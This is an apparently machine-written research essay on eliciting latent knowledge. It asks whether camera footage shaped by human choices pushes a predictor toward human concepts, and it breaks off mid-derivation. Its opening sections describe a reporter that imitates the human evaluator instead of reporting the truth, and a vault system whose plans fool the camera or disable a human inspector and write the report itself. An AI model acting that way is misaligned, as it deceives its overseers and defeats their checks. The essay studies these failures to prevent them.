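# Whether human-shaped sensor data weakens the camera-watching predictor thought experiment in eliciting latent knowledge

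## The vault camera, the predictor and the problem of translation

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model trained to predict the world may infer facts that human observers can't see. The problem is how to train it to report those facts when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and explained it with a thought experiment about a diamond, a vault and a camera. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that hold up in the worst case, published the paper.

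*ARC's first technical report*, an announcement from the Alignment Research Center, presents the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model that predicts camera footage might represent the vault in terms no person uses, and then nobody could simply look up whether the diamond is there. But this might not happen, because people designed the camera, chose where to point it and built the vault, so the footage may already push a model trained on it toward human concepts.

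### A plan that looks good on camera

The SmartVault is a building with many sensors and actuators, and its owner wants it to protect a diamond. She can watch the room through a camera, but she does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so she builds an AI to operate them.

The core of that AI is the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the forecast video and say whether the outcome looks good. The developers collect such judgments and train a second model to imitate them. The system then runs many action sequences through the predictor, scores the forecast videos with the second model, and carries out the sequence whose video scores best.

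The search scores each sequence of actions by its video. Suppose one sequence keeps the thief out, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a convincing fake on the pedestal. Both videos appear to show the diamond in place, so the search has no reason to prefer the first. Even without a malicious machine, a search over enough sequences can find some that make the video look right without protecting the diamond.

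Christiano and colleagues list several ways that footage of people who appear safe and happy could mislead: the data may not be coming from the camera, the photodetectors may have failed, the camera may work perfectly but point at a moving picture, or the people may be real but actors.

The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps watching one another. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but do not rely on them, because extra sensors may stop helping once the system's plans become sophisticated enough. They also consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it. A human inspector who visits the vault is another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

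Christiano and colleagues base their own remedy on the accuracy of the forecast. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond *because* a thief will put a screen in front of the lens, then the screen has to figure somewhere in the predictor's internal calculation. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the screen. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge and use informal criteria instead, including that some feature of the computation tracks the fact reliably and that the predictor forecasts better because of it. They also consider only plain questions with plain answers, such as whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, and set aside border cases, such as a thief who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

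### Two reporters with the same score

To get at this knowledge, the developers add a reporter to the network, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on situations in which people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious to the people watching. The developers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

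To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a web of variables in which the probability of each one depends on the variables that feed into it. The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the planned actions, computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off the later footage. The person watching also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. One may be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such variable and instead have one for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies it.

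Translation is easy enough in this case. The reporter searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers those coordinates, and gives that option as its answer. A reporter that works this way is a direct translator. A human simulator instead takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that belief as its answer.

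A little notation makes the difference exact. Let w be one complete history of the room that the predictor considers possible, and P(w) the probability the predictor gives it. Let T(w) be 1 if the diamond is in the vault in that history and 0 if it is gone. Let H(w) be the probability that a person would give to "the diamond is in the vault" after watching the footage that w produces. Then the two reporters give these probabilities that the diamond is safe:

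Direct translator: the sum over all w of P(w) × T(w)

Human simulator: the sum over all w of P(w) × H(w)

The two reporters differ in only one factor. Wherever people read the footage correctly, H(w) and T(w) agree, so the reporters do too. They disagree about a plan for which the predictor assigns 99% probability to histories in which the thief removes the diamond and leaves a flawless image in front of the lens, and 1% to histories in which the diamond stays. The direct translator reports a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, while the human simulator reports near certainty that it is, because a person who saw that footage would be nearly certain.

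The training data contain only cases that people can judge, so both reporters get the same score and training does not favour either one. If the people labelling the videos sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call the bad reporter an evaluation simulator, because what it imitates need not be a person. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, any training method that is indifferent among agents that perform equally well could still produce the simulator. The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does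 not show how often training would go wrong, and real training methods usually favour some solutions over others with the same score.

Their proof also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the two reporters can score equally well even when the predictor uses entirely human concepts. A mismatch in concepts puts the honest reporter at a further disadvantage. The less the predictor's variables resemble human ones, the longer the dictionary the honest reporter needs, and with a very large predictor, translating may be harder than simulating a person.

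### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues found the mismatch through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the method yields a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. The builder may then ask for details and find a contradiction in them, or argue that training would produce the honest reporter. If neither works, the builder needs a new method.

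Training on easy questions failed to rule out the human simulator. The builder next proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label the results, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 7, 12 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, as the builder intended. The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons within the human understanding of the world but checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes every test but misses an attack that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to people.

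Perhaps people could then learn the missing facts, with AI assistants to speed up the science. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may produce predictive knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues offer protein folding as an intuitive example. Training a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, might take much less computation than training a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The difference matters because they want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.

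The builder's last proposal along this line is to let people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best and use it to label the videos. But that net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it would predict the footage very well but be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything. This problem is called ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of variables and relations that a person or model uses to describe the world.

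In this game, a method must work even if the predictor operates as the breaker describes, "regardless of how likely that is", and Christiano and colleagues say they accept odd counterexamples that seem "plausible but unlikely". They worry that a method that works on AI systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with too little warning to develop another. They also expect the worst case to be easier to study, because ruling out a bad idea on paper takes less time than running the experiment.

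The breaker, too, must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new ideas, included "arbitrarily severe" mismatches among the conditions that a proposal had to survive. Entrants could also argue that some of the listed conditions were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

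That second option leaves room for an argument from human-made cameras, which the builder would use to attack the breaker's story about the predictor. If the argument worked, the predictor would learn human concepts from the footage without forecasting any worse, as it might if those concepts were forced on it. But to win under ARC's rules, the builder would have to show that footage of this kind leaves no plausible room for a severe mismatch. Showing that human concepts are the likelier result would not be enough, although it would matter a great deal to anyone asking how often the failure would occur in practice.

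### Three kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues describe three forms a mismatch could take, and they do not take them equally seriously.

In the textbook form of the translation problem, the AI uses a deeper physics than people do. People think in rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in atoms, or people have the standard model of particle physics while the AI has vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful mental picture and a source of simple examples, but they don't think it very likely. They add in a footnote that it would be an unusually favourable case, because human science might well keep pace with gradient descent by tracing how the new structures give rise to the old ones, and the right translation would probably be fairly easy to identify. The (x, y, z) predictor is closest to this form. It helps explain what translation means, but it is a poor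 guide to how hard translation might get.

A mismatch can also arise when an AI uses higher-level abstractions that people lack. It might make long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. One could still derive predictions about individuals from these principles, and the AI should be good at forecasting what individuals say. Even so, a reporter trained on it might end up as the human simulator.

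Christiano and colleagues worry most, "by far", about a messy way of modelling the world that is neither higher- nor lower-level than ours, and that people might not recognise as abstraction at all. In the footnote, they try to describe what this could look like. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about particular things, or it might reason directly from a large web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. They say their main concern is models that reflect reality usefully but that we lack the language to discuss.

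Christiano and colleagues offer thin evidence for this. They point to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. The unrecognised structures may be alien, or they may be familiar ones that nobody has decoded yet. Christiano and colleagues accept that it is "certainly possible" that these models think mostly in human concepts, and they end the footnote by granting that the optimistic stories are plausible too. They estimated that identifying the predictor's ontology made up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the difficulty remaining in ELK. A possibility is enough under the rules of their game, but it gives little basis for forecasting what a predictor trained on vault footage would be like.

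### Who made the camera

Christiano and colleagues mention the human origin of the equipment twice in their appendices, both times in passing. In one place they consider that people, and all the sensors people use, are part of the world the predictor has to model, so it must represent them in detail. They doubt that this helps, because the human simulator captures that part of the world as well as the direct translator does, and more simply.

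The other place is a worked example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. People in this world cannot see single cells. Their instruments count the live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they use changes in the counts to infer objects, such as a five-cell object that travels diagonally. The predictor models the individual cells. Christiano and colleagues remark that the observations are "created by humans for humans", and use this only to assume that reading the observations off the predictor's model takes little computation.

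The example also assumes, without argument, that the predictor learns the true cells, although the observations it must match are coarse counts made by human instruments to suit human eyes. This is a fair stipulation in a counterexample, but it doesn't establish whether a real predictor would learn the cells or the objects that the instruments were made to show. That depends on how learning works. The vault raises the same question and involves more human choices, because people decided what the camera registers, where it points, and what stands in the room, down to the pedestal under the diamond. Those choices might affect which concepts the predictor forms.

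## The two arguments, and where human choices enter a recording

The objection from human-made cameras has no standard written version. The four premises below are reconstructed from scattered remarks, often made in discussions of other problems.

1. Recordings carry human choices. People decide what a sensor registers, where it points and which recordings to keep, and they made or arranged much of what it records.
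2. These choices make human concepts more useful for prediction. A model that keeps track of diamonds, doors and people forecasts such recordings more accurately, or with less computation, than a model that does without them.
3. Predictors therefore form these concepts in readable form. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, can find them.
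4. Readable concepts make honest reporting easier to train, because the direct translator then needs only a short dictionary.

If all four hold, a predictor trained on vault footage is less likely to develop the messy, unrecognisable ontology that most worries Christiano and colleagues.

Each step can fail on its own. If someone aims a camera at turbulent smoke, the footage reflects a human choice, but no everyday concept helps predict how the smoke will move. A concept may help with prediction while the network stores it in a form that no simple probe can read. Even if the concepts are human and readable, training may still produce the human simulator, an outcome that the theorems of Friedl and colleagues allow.

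The nearest published statement of the first premise comes from ecology. Vallego (2026), in *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, argues that developers' choices of sensors, data and objectives let human priorities determine what counts as important in an environment. Vallego criticizes this and wants models that also attend to chemical signals and animal calls, but doesn't conclude that the models will think as people do. A model that learns by reducing its prediction errors might treat a fungus and a tree root as one object because their chemistry is inseparable, and people may have no word for that category. The example is hypothetical and involves chemical sensors, which a vault camera lacks. Still, it shows that someone can accept the premise about human choices and reject the one about readable human concepts.

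### The case for structure and scale

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. More than one set of variables can predict the same recordings.
2. Training favours variables that predict well for the computation they take. Which variables these are depends on the regularities of the world and the size of the model.
3. Human choices determine which events a recording shows and in how much detail, but they seldom alter which variables predict those events best.
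4. A larger model can afford variables that people could not work with, wherever those variables predict better.

The human origin of the recordings therefore gives little reason to expect human concepts in a large predictor. But the predictor could still learn them for another reason. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has compact summaries which many kinds of mind will come to use. If that is true, a predictor could arrive at human concepts with no help from the camera's makers, so expecting alien concepts requires a further argument.

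Del Rivo gives three in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that asks whether an artificial general intelligence (an AI at or above human level across most tasks) would think in concepts people can understand.

Del Rivo's first reason is that the world can be divided into concepts in many ways. What people find worth naming depends on their needs and on how their brains work, and an alien visitor might divide up the same planet differently. Del Rivo thinks this applies to some concepts more than others. This reason barely weakens the argument from human-shaped data, and may even support it. If reality doesn't determine which concepts a model uses, something else must, and the make-up of the training recordings could be one factor, along with the model's architecture and its task. Del Rivo expects human concepts only if developers try to produce them. Using human cameras might count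 as trying, even though nobody intended it that way.

The other two grounds are harder to accommodate. The first is that better concepts than ours may exist, and a system under pressure to predict accurately may find them. Del Rivo admits that using them could take more work, since computing a cannonball's flight from quantum mechanics takes far more work than using classical mechanics. But a more advanced concept can also make a problem easier, as when a mathematician recognises a new problem as an instance of a structure she already understands, and Del Rivo expects any extra work to matter less as systems improve. The second is that the underlying truth about the world may be alien. If it is, and if that truth shapes what a model learns, better models will move further from human concepts. Del Rivo treats the two grounds separately because some concepts could be more useful than others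 even if the world has no single true description.

How much this threatens the vault example depends on the kind of concept. Del Rivo considers perceptual concepts fairly safe. These include kinds of things such as tables and dogs, simple qualities such as roundness, and particular individuals such as "this diamond", one of the essay's own examples. Unlike physics, the concept of a dog has changed very little since the ancient Greeks, and there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are at much greater risk, as are specialised ones invented for a purpose, like the pawn in chess.

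Del Rivo's claim about perceptual concepts assumes that the system has already learned to pick out the thing people mean, and argues that it would then have little reason to drift away. Whether the system would learn to do so in the first place is a separate question. Del Rivo offers a plausibility argument and no experiment. If the argument is right, the predictor might have a recognisable variable for the diamond's place on the pedestal and an unrecognisable one for how a thief fools the camera.

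The two arguments therefore conflict most directly over whether human choices change which variables predict best. The answer may differ from one kind of choice to another.

### Where a choice can enter

All recordings carry human choices, simply because people built the instruments. This premise becomes useful only once it is clear how those choices affect the data.

Let s be what happens in the world around an instrument. Let a be the aim, which covers where and when the instrument points and whether anyone keeps the result. The instrument itself is a function g that turns the scene and the aim into a recording, x = g(s, a). Then, apart from a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one,

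frequency of x in the training data = the sum, over all pairs (s, a) with g(s, a) = x, of q(s) × q(a | s)

Here q(s) is how often scene s occurs, and q(a | s) is how often people choose aim a and keep the result when that scene occurs. The function g represents sensor design, and q(a | s) represents framing. The built environment affects q(s), because some scenes occur only where people have put up walls and furniture.

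A predictor receives only the recordings, which aren't labeled with the factor responsible for a given regularity. But the factors have different effects. An instrument can make two different scenes look the same. Framing can make what appears in a recording depend on what interests people. The built environment changes the regularities of the scene itself, and those regularities remain whichever instrument records the scene.

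### Sensor design

Light from a surface has some strength at every wavelength. A colour camera reduces it to three numbers at each point, and each number is a weighted sum:

c(i) = the sum over wavelengths λ of L(λ) × r(i, λ), for i = red, green, blue

L(λ) is the strength of the light at wavelength λ, and r(i, λ) is the response of colour channel i at that wavelength. Engineers choose the filters so that the three channels' responses roughly match those of the three kinds of cone cell in the human eye. Two lights with different spectra can give the same three sums, so they look identical to a person and nearly identical to the camera. Most colour cameras also block infrared light, which a silicon sensor would otherwise register.

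Video formats also reflect the limits of human vision in time and detail. Common frame rates, from 24 to 60 frames a second, are high enough for people to see smooth motion. Lossy compression usually keeps only a quarter as many colour samples as brightness samples and stores fine texture more coarsely than broad shapes, because viewers seldom notice these losses.

All of this removes information. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so a thermal camera could tell a warm diamond from a warm glass copy by how fast each one cools. An ordinary camera does not register the difference. A variable that distinguishes the two would not help a predictor trained on ordinary footage unless the difference affects something visible later. To this extent, human sensor design does limit the alien concepts a predictor might form, because the footage lacks evidence for them.

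Matching the sensor to the human eye does much less to select human concepts from those that remain. Many sets of variables can account for the same pixels, including the grid of (x, y, z) positions in ARC's example. The match ensures only that the predictor and the person start from similar evidence, which they may still organise differently.

Developers also discard much of what the video format kept. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model of the same name that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The model learns by predicting a learned summary of the hidden parts of a clip, rather than their pixels. It takes in four frames a second, far too few for a person to see smooth motion, and for most of its training each frame was 256 pixels across. Its training clips lasted 4 seconds (16 frames) at first and 16 seconds (64 frames) later.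 The need to limit computation explains these settings better than human eyesight does, but they still suit human activity. Someone can pour a drink in a few seconds, whereas a hummingbird's wingbeat is too fast to follow at four frames a second and a crystal's growth is too slow to show in 16 seconds.

### Framing

People point cameras at things that interest them. They start recording when something is about to happen, keep the subject in view, and usually stop when it is over. The recordings therefore contain evidence of what the person holding the camera considered a thing or an event.

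Chávez Heras and Blanke traced such habits in the photographs behind one machine vision system, which the BBC used to caption several hundred hours of its television archive for an experimental programme in 2018. It was trained on Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 annotated photographs from Flickr. Chávez Heras and Blanke recovered camera settings for 68,085 of them. Canon and Nikon made over 64% of the cameras. About half the photographs (50.7%) were taken at focal lengths between 35 and 85 millimetres, around what photographers call a normal lens, and only 1.6% were taken with the longest telephoto lenses. 74% were taken at one of three fairly wide apertures.

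These settings suggest that the photographers were keen amateurs with good equipment. Chávez Heras and Blanke argue that a system trained on their pictures inherits an "implied optical perspective". The photographer chooses the lens, the distance and the moment, though people tend to treat photographs as traces of the world. A wide aperture can keep the subject sharp while it blurs the background, and the pixels then show which object the photographer meant. A model could plausibly pick up a human division of the scene this way, even without labels. But the figures describe photographers' habits, and Chávez Heras and Blanke did not use them to measure which concepts the captioning system had formed.

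People continue to select footage after it is recorded. Assran and colleagues describe their training data in unusual detail, and *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) gives more information about three of the collections they used.

| Collection | What it holds | Items | Share of training draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Clips of a few seconds showing simple motions, such as throwing or uncovering something | 168,000 | 5.6% |
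| Kinetics | Clips of about ten seconds showing human actions, such as kayaking or ironing | 733,000 | 18.8% |
| HowTo100M | YouTube tutorials | 1.1 million | 31.8% |
| YT-Temporal-1B, after selection | General YouTube scenes | 19 million | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | Still photographs | 1 million | 25.0% |

Most of the items are general YouTube scenes, but these account for fewer than one in five draws. A single Something-Something clip comes up about 34 times as often as a single YouTube scene. Tutorials account for the largest share of draws. People selected them less carefully than the Kinetics clips, but somebody made each one to show other people how to do something.

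Assran and colleagues also filtered the YouTube footage by its similarity to videos of human activity. They cut it at scene changes and dropped scenes shorter than four seconds, which left 316 million scenes. The image model DINOv2 converted the middle frame of each scene into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the scenes into 1.5 million groups. The researchers then assigned clips to these groups from four smaller collections: Kinetics, Something-Something, COIN (instructional videos) and EPIC-KITCHENS (videos people filmed from their own viewpoint in kitchens). They kept a group only if it received at least one of these clips. This left about 210,000 groups, or 14%, containing 115 million scenes.

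The surviving groups did not count equally. Group c had the weight

w(c) = the sum over the four collections d of w(d) × N(d, c) / N(d)

where N(d) is the number of clips in collection d, and N(d, c) is how many of them fell in group c. Kinetics had a weight w(d) of 0.7, Something-Something and COIN had 0.125 each, and EPIC-KITCHENS had 0.05. A group that attracted 1% of the Kinetics clips and nothing else would have a weight of 0.007, while a group that attracted 1% of the EPIC-KITCHENS clips would have 0.0005.

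The stated purpose was to remove noisy material such as cartoons and clip art, but the rule also removes any scene whose middle frame looks unlike everything in four collections showing people doing things. This rule is a much stronger human influence on the data than the choice of colour filters.

Filtering's effect on the model is harder to interpret. Assran and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered YouTube footage and tested how well a probe could classify videos and images from each model's internal activity. For a model with 300 million parameters, filtering raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.5% on COIN, from 70.9% to 73.1% on Something-Something, and from 82.9% to 84.6% on Kinetics, but only from 80.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet. For a model with a billion parameters, the gains on the three video datasets shrank to 2.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.1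 points.

All three tests that improved came from collections that had guided the filter, whereas ImageNet had not guided it. The filter seems to have prepared the model better for particular kinds of footage, with little sign that it moved the model toward human categories in general. The tests also measure only whether a probe can recover a human label, so a model could improve on all of them while also forming concepts that nobody has a label for.

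Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same selection method in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* to train VANE, a model that is closer to ARC's predictor because it forecasts each frame from the ones before it. They retrieved extra video that resembled the same four collections, and extra images that resembled sets that include pictures of birds, food, pets and cars. VANE mainly forecasts DINOv2's summary of the next frame, with the pixels as a secondary task. This adds a human decision about which details matter, but that decision is part of the training objective and would be there even if the camera had recorded at random. The vault's predictor forecasts the footage itself, so it gets no such help.

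Framing can also be much less deliberate. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) trained a video model on recordings from BabyView, an 868-hour collection made with cameras on the heads of children between six months and three years old. No photographer composes these shots, but the camera turns with the child's head, so the child's attention still affects what it records.

### The built environment

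Human choices can also come before the camera, because people make objects so that other people can find them, tell them apart and use them. A door has a frame and a handle at hand height. A warning sign has a colour that stands out from its surroundings. A factory makes thousands of mugs in one shape, and each mug stays in one piece when someone picks it up.

In such cases a human concept helped to produce the regularity that a predictor has to learn. The designer had the idea of a mug before the mug existed, and people go on treating it as one. Del Rivo's pawn is another example. To someone who doesn't know chess, a pawn is a small piece of wood. But players move it according to the rules, so a model would predict footage of chess games much better if it had some equivalent of "pawn". Del Rivo mentions specialised concepts as a reason to expect AI systems to invent unfamiliar ones, but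 the same reasoning suggests that when people are playing, a predictor would have to learn their concepts.

In *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025) tested how well the objects in a video predict what people are doing. They studied twelve popular video collections, including Kinetics and Something-Something. One AI model described individual frames in words, and a second reduced each description to a list of visible objects. They then tested how well text models could choose the right label for a video using only its list of objects. For many videos the list was enough. A piano suggests that someone is playing the piano, and a brush, a sponge and a palette suggest make-up.

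They also separated general knowledge from the peculiarities of a video collection. A text model with no training on the collection can connect a piano with piano playing, but only a model trained on it will learn that mirrors and bouquets often appear in the background of its make-up videos. The piano example reflects the built environment, because people make pianos to be played. The bouquets have more to do with where people film themselves and which videos the collectors chose.

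This is good evidence that manufactured objects in video carry information about human activity, but weaker evidence about a predictor's concepts, because the researchers began with human words for the objects and human labels for the activities. A predictor might use the link between pianos and moving fingers through variables that match neither those words nor those labels.

The built environment also complicates the opposing argument, which holds that the structure of the world determines which variables predict best. People created much of the structure in a furnished room. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that a predictor of indoor footage will learn about doors and mugs, and attribute this to how doors and mugs behave. The two sides disagree more sharply about places where people built little and about regularities that nobody designed.

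### Cases that separate the channels

Internet video usually has all three kinds of human influence at once. Some other instruments have fewer.

| Instrument | Sensor design | Framing | Built environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed security camera | Close to human vision by day | One choice of position | Strong in a shop or corridor |
| Wildlife camera trap | Close to human vision by day, infrared at night | Position, and a trigger for warm moving bodies | Almost absent |
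| Lidar on a car | Unlike human vision | Largely follows the roads | Strong in a city |
| Satellite radiometer | Unlike human vision, with wavelengths chosen for physical measurement | Largely follows the orbit | Slight |

Once someone has mounted a security camera, it records the empty corridor as well as the burglary. In the notation above, q(a | s) no longer depends on s, so we can't infer from the aim which events people found interesting. But if the owner later deletes footage of quiet nights and a developer trains a model on the rest, the training data again reflect someone's idea of what counts as an incident.

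A camera trap may be miles from any person or manufactured object, but human choices still shape what it records. It usually starts recording when a warm body moves in front of it, because its designers wanted pictures of animals. This trigger is a crude version of the human concept "animal", and it determines what enters the data before anyone looks at the pictures. Researchers add to this selection by placing the trap beside a trail at the height of the species they are studying, and by discarding the frames without an animal.

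Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse, usually at a wavelength people can't see. It produces a cloud of points in space, which resembles ARC's (x, y, z) predictor more than human sight. But a lidar on a city car still records kerbs, parked vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, so changing the sensor removes the match with human vision while keeping the built environment in the data. Flying the same instrument over a forest would remove most of the built environment too.

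A satellite radiometer measures radiation from the Earth, often in patches kilometres wide and at infrared or microwave wavelengths. Most of what it records is ocean, cloud and land. Engineers still shape the data by choosing wavelengths from which physicists can work out temperature or humidity. These choices favour theoretical concepts, which Del Rivo considers more likely to be overtaken by alien ones.

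### What the vault camera has

The vault camera is designed to suit human vision almost by definition, because people judge plans by looking at its predicted footage and need to understand what they see. If the predictor also learns from the SmartVault's other sensors, only part of its training data matches human vision.

Framing reflects human choices less here than in internet video. The predictor can learn something about what matters to the owner from her decision to point the camera at the diamond, but the view does not follow events. A fixed position can also affect a model in ways unrelated to human concepts. Assran and colleagues trained a second version of their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video to forecast the effects of a robot arm's movements. They moved the camera around the robot's base, between roughly 35 and 85 degrees, and had the arm make random movements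 at each position. For each pair of neighbouring frames, they computed the movement that best explained the change according to the model. The inferred directions were rotated by an angle that varied almost linearly with the camera's position.

So a human choice of viewpoint clearly affected the model's coordinates but didn't make them any more human. Translation would be easy in this case, because a single rotation corrects most of the error. Other effects of camera placement may not be so simple.

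In a realistic vault, the predictor might get some of the missing framing from earlier training on other video. V-JEPA 2-AC builds on a model that had already learned from internet video, and a developer could prepare the vault's predictor in the same way. It would then bring whatever it had learned from tutorials and action clips to its training on the vault. ARC's thought experiment neither requires this step nor rules it out.

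The built environment is the strongest of the three in the vault. People cut the diamond, built the pedestal and put a door in the wall. A thief's bag and screen are manufactured too, and human thieves act on human motives. So on ordinary nights the footage shows things that people made to be recognised and people who behave in familiar ways.

Christiano and colleagues expect that developers may have to train the predictor in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated sequences of actions in the vault. The later sequences may produce scenes that nobody designed and that have no counterpart in internet video. Human-shaped data gives the least support for human concepts in those scenes, where people also most need the reporter's answers about what has happened to the diamond.

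## When prediction favours the variables people use

People point cameras at things they have words for. The argument from human-made cameras depends on this habit making human concepts more useful to a predictor. But a model with limited capacity can still leave out a useful concept in favour of other variables. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how aiming the camera affects which variables the model keeps.

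### Forty bits for a diamond

One way to score a forecast is to count the bits it takes to correct it, that is, to record the actual frame for someone who already has the forecast. A variable is worth something if knowing it makes the corrections shorter:

value of a variable = bits saved in a frame where it is relevant × share of frames where it is relevant

Suppose that the variable "diamond position" saves a predictor 40 bits in any frame that shows the diamond. The owner's camera points at the pedestal and the diamond appears in 90% of frames, so the variable saves an average of 36 bits a frame. If the camera pointed at random places in the building, the diamond would appear in 1% of frames and the average saving would be 0.4 bits. A variable for the pattern of dust on the lens saves only 2 bits a frame, but it does so wherever the camera points.

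A model with room for only one variable represents the diamond's position if someone aimed the camera, and the dust pattern if nobody did. A model with room for two represents both whether or not someone aimed the camera, so aiming affects only what the smaller model represents.

We can now add 50 variables that describe how small patches of the diamond's surface reflect light. Any 49 of them are useless, but all 50 together save 44 bits in the frames that show the diamond. A model that has all 50 gains nothing more from knowing the diamond's position.

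| Variables kept | Room needed | Bits a frame, aimed camera | Bits a frame, random camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond position | 1 | 36 | 0.4 |
| Diamond position and dust | 2 | 38 | 2.4 |
| Fine set | 50 | 39.6 | 0.44 |
| Fine set and dust | 51 | 41.6 | 2.44 |

With an aimed camera and room for 2 to 49 variables, the best choice is diamond position and dust. With room for 50, the fine set alone is better, at 39.6 bits to 38. With room for 51, the best choice is the fine set plus dust, still without diamond position. Extra capacity first adds dust alongside diamond position, the variable people use, and later replaces diamond position with the fine set.

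In a real network, capacity is more like a price than a fixed number of places. If each variable costs c bits a frame, the fine set beats diamond position when

39.6 − 50c > 36 − c, which means c < 0.073 or so

For the random camera, the same comparison gives c < 0.0008, approximately. Aiming the camera makes the diamond's position 90 times as useful for prediction, but it also makes the fine set worth having at a value of c 90 times as high. Aiming favours any variables that help predict the diamond's appearance, whether or not people use them. This weakens the argument's second premise, because aiming the camera can lead a predictor to devote more of its capacity to diamonds without making it represent them in the variables people use.

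The replacement is guaranteed with these numbers, but a real vault may have no such set of surface variables. There is some experimental support for the idea that a model with limited capacity represents some variables accurately rather than all of them roughly. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) simulated a world with eight hidden variables. They trained encoders (networks that turn an observation into a short list of numbers) with fewer than eight outputs. An encoder with M outputs recovered M of the variables well and the rest poorly. They leave open which variables a model keeps.

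### Whether the diamond survives inside the finer set

In the toy case, "diamond position" is redundant only in that it saves no further bits. The 50 surface variables still imply where the diamond is, and a predictor may work that out to forecast how the patches will move. A diamond is rigid, so its patches move together, and six numbers (three for position and three for orientation) determine where they all go. Computing those six numbers once takes less work than forecasting 50 patches separately, so a predictor under pressure to save computation would have something close to the human variable as an intermediate step.

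That pressure may vanish when a program has enough memory. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels, in which a player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly by listing the right action for every pixel, without using the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half". A program that has to be short uses those abstractions to play equally well.

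A defender of natural abstractions replied in the comments that reasoning at the lower level is correct but inefficient, and that a system that never used abstractions might need exponentially more computation or data. This is persuasive for a model of the whole world, but less so for a model of one diamond in one room, where working without abstractions may take very little extra computation or data.

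A predictor can also keep a familiar variable in a form that is harder to find. In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists watch a Game of Life grid through two sensors that each detect whether one cell is alive. Each sensor fires 0.1% of the time. By chance, sensor B would fire exactly 100 steps after sensor A in 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this in 0.01%. They suspect an object travels between the sensors and name it a glider.

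One predictive model fills a Game of Life grid with random live cells, applies the game's rules for 1,000 steps and reads off two sensors. It has a variable for every cell but none for gliders. However, someone who treats the cells as independent will predict no link between the sensors. To explain the link, they have to notice gliders, which are arrangements of five live cells that reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

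In this sense the model contains the human concept of a glider as the reason for a correlation, although no part of the model stores or computes that concept. ARC hopes to find such reasons automatically but is unsure whether the method would still recognise gliders that arise in unusual ways. An ordinary probe would have to learn the five-cell pattern for itself. A human concept can therefore be needed to explain why a predictor succeeds, yet be absent from the activations a probe reads.

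### Why recordings alone do not fix the variables

The toy case started from a list of candidate variables, but a network has no such list. The network can divide the same information among its variables in many ways, some of which let it predict every recording equally well.

Suppose that a matrix A turns a list of hidden variables z into the recording x:

x = Az

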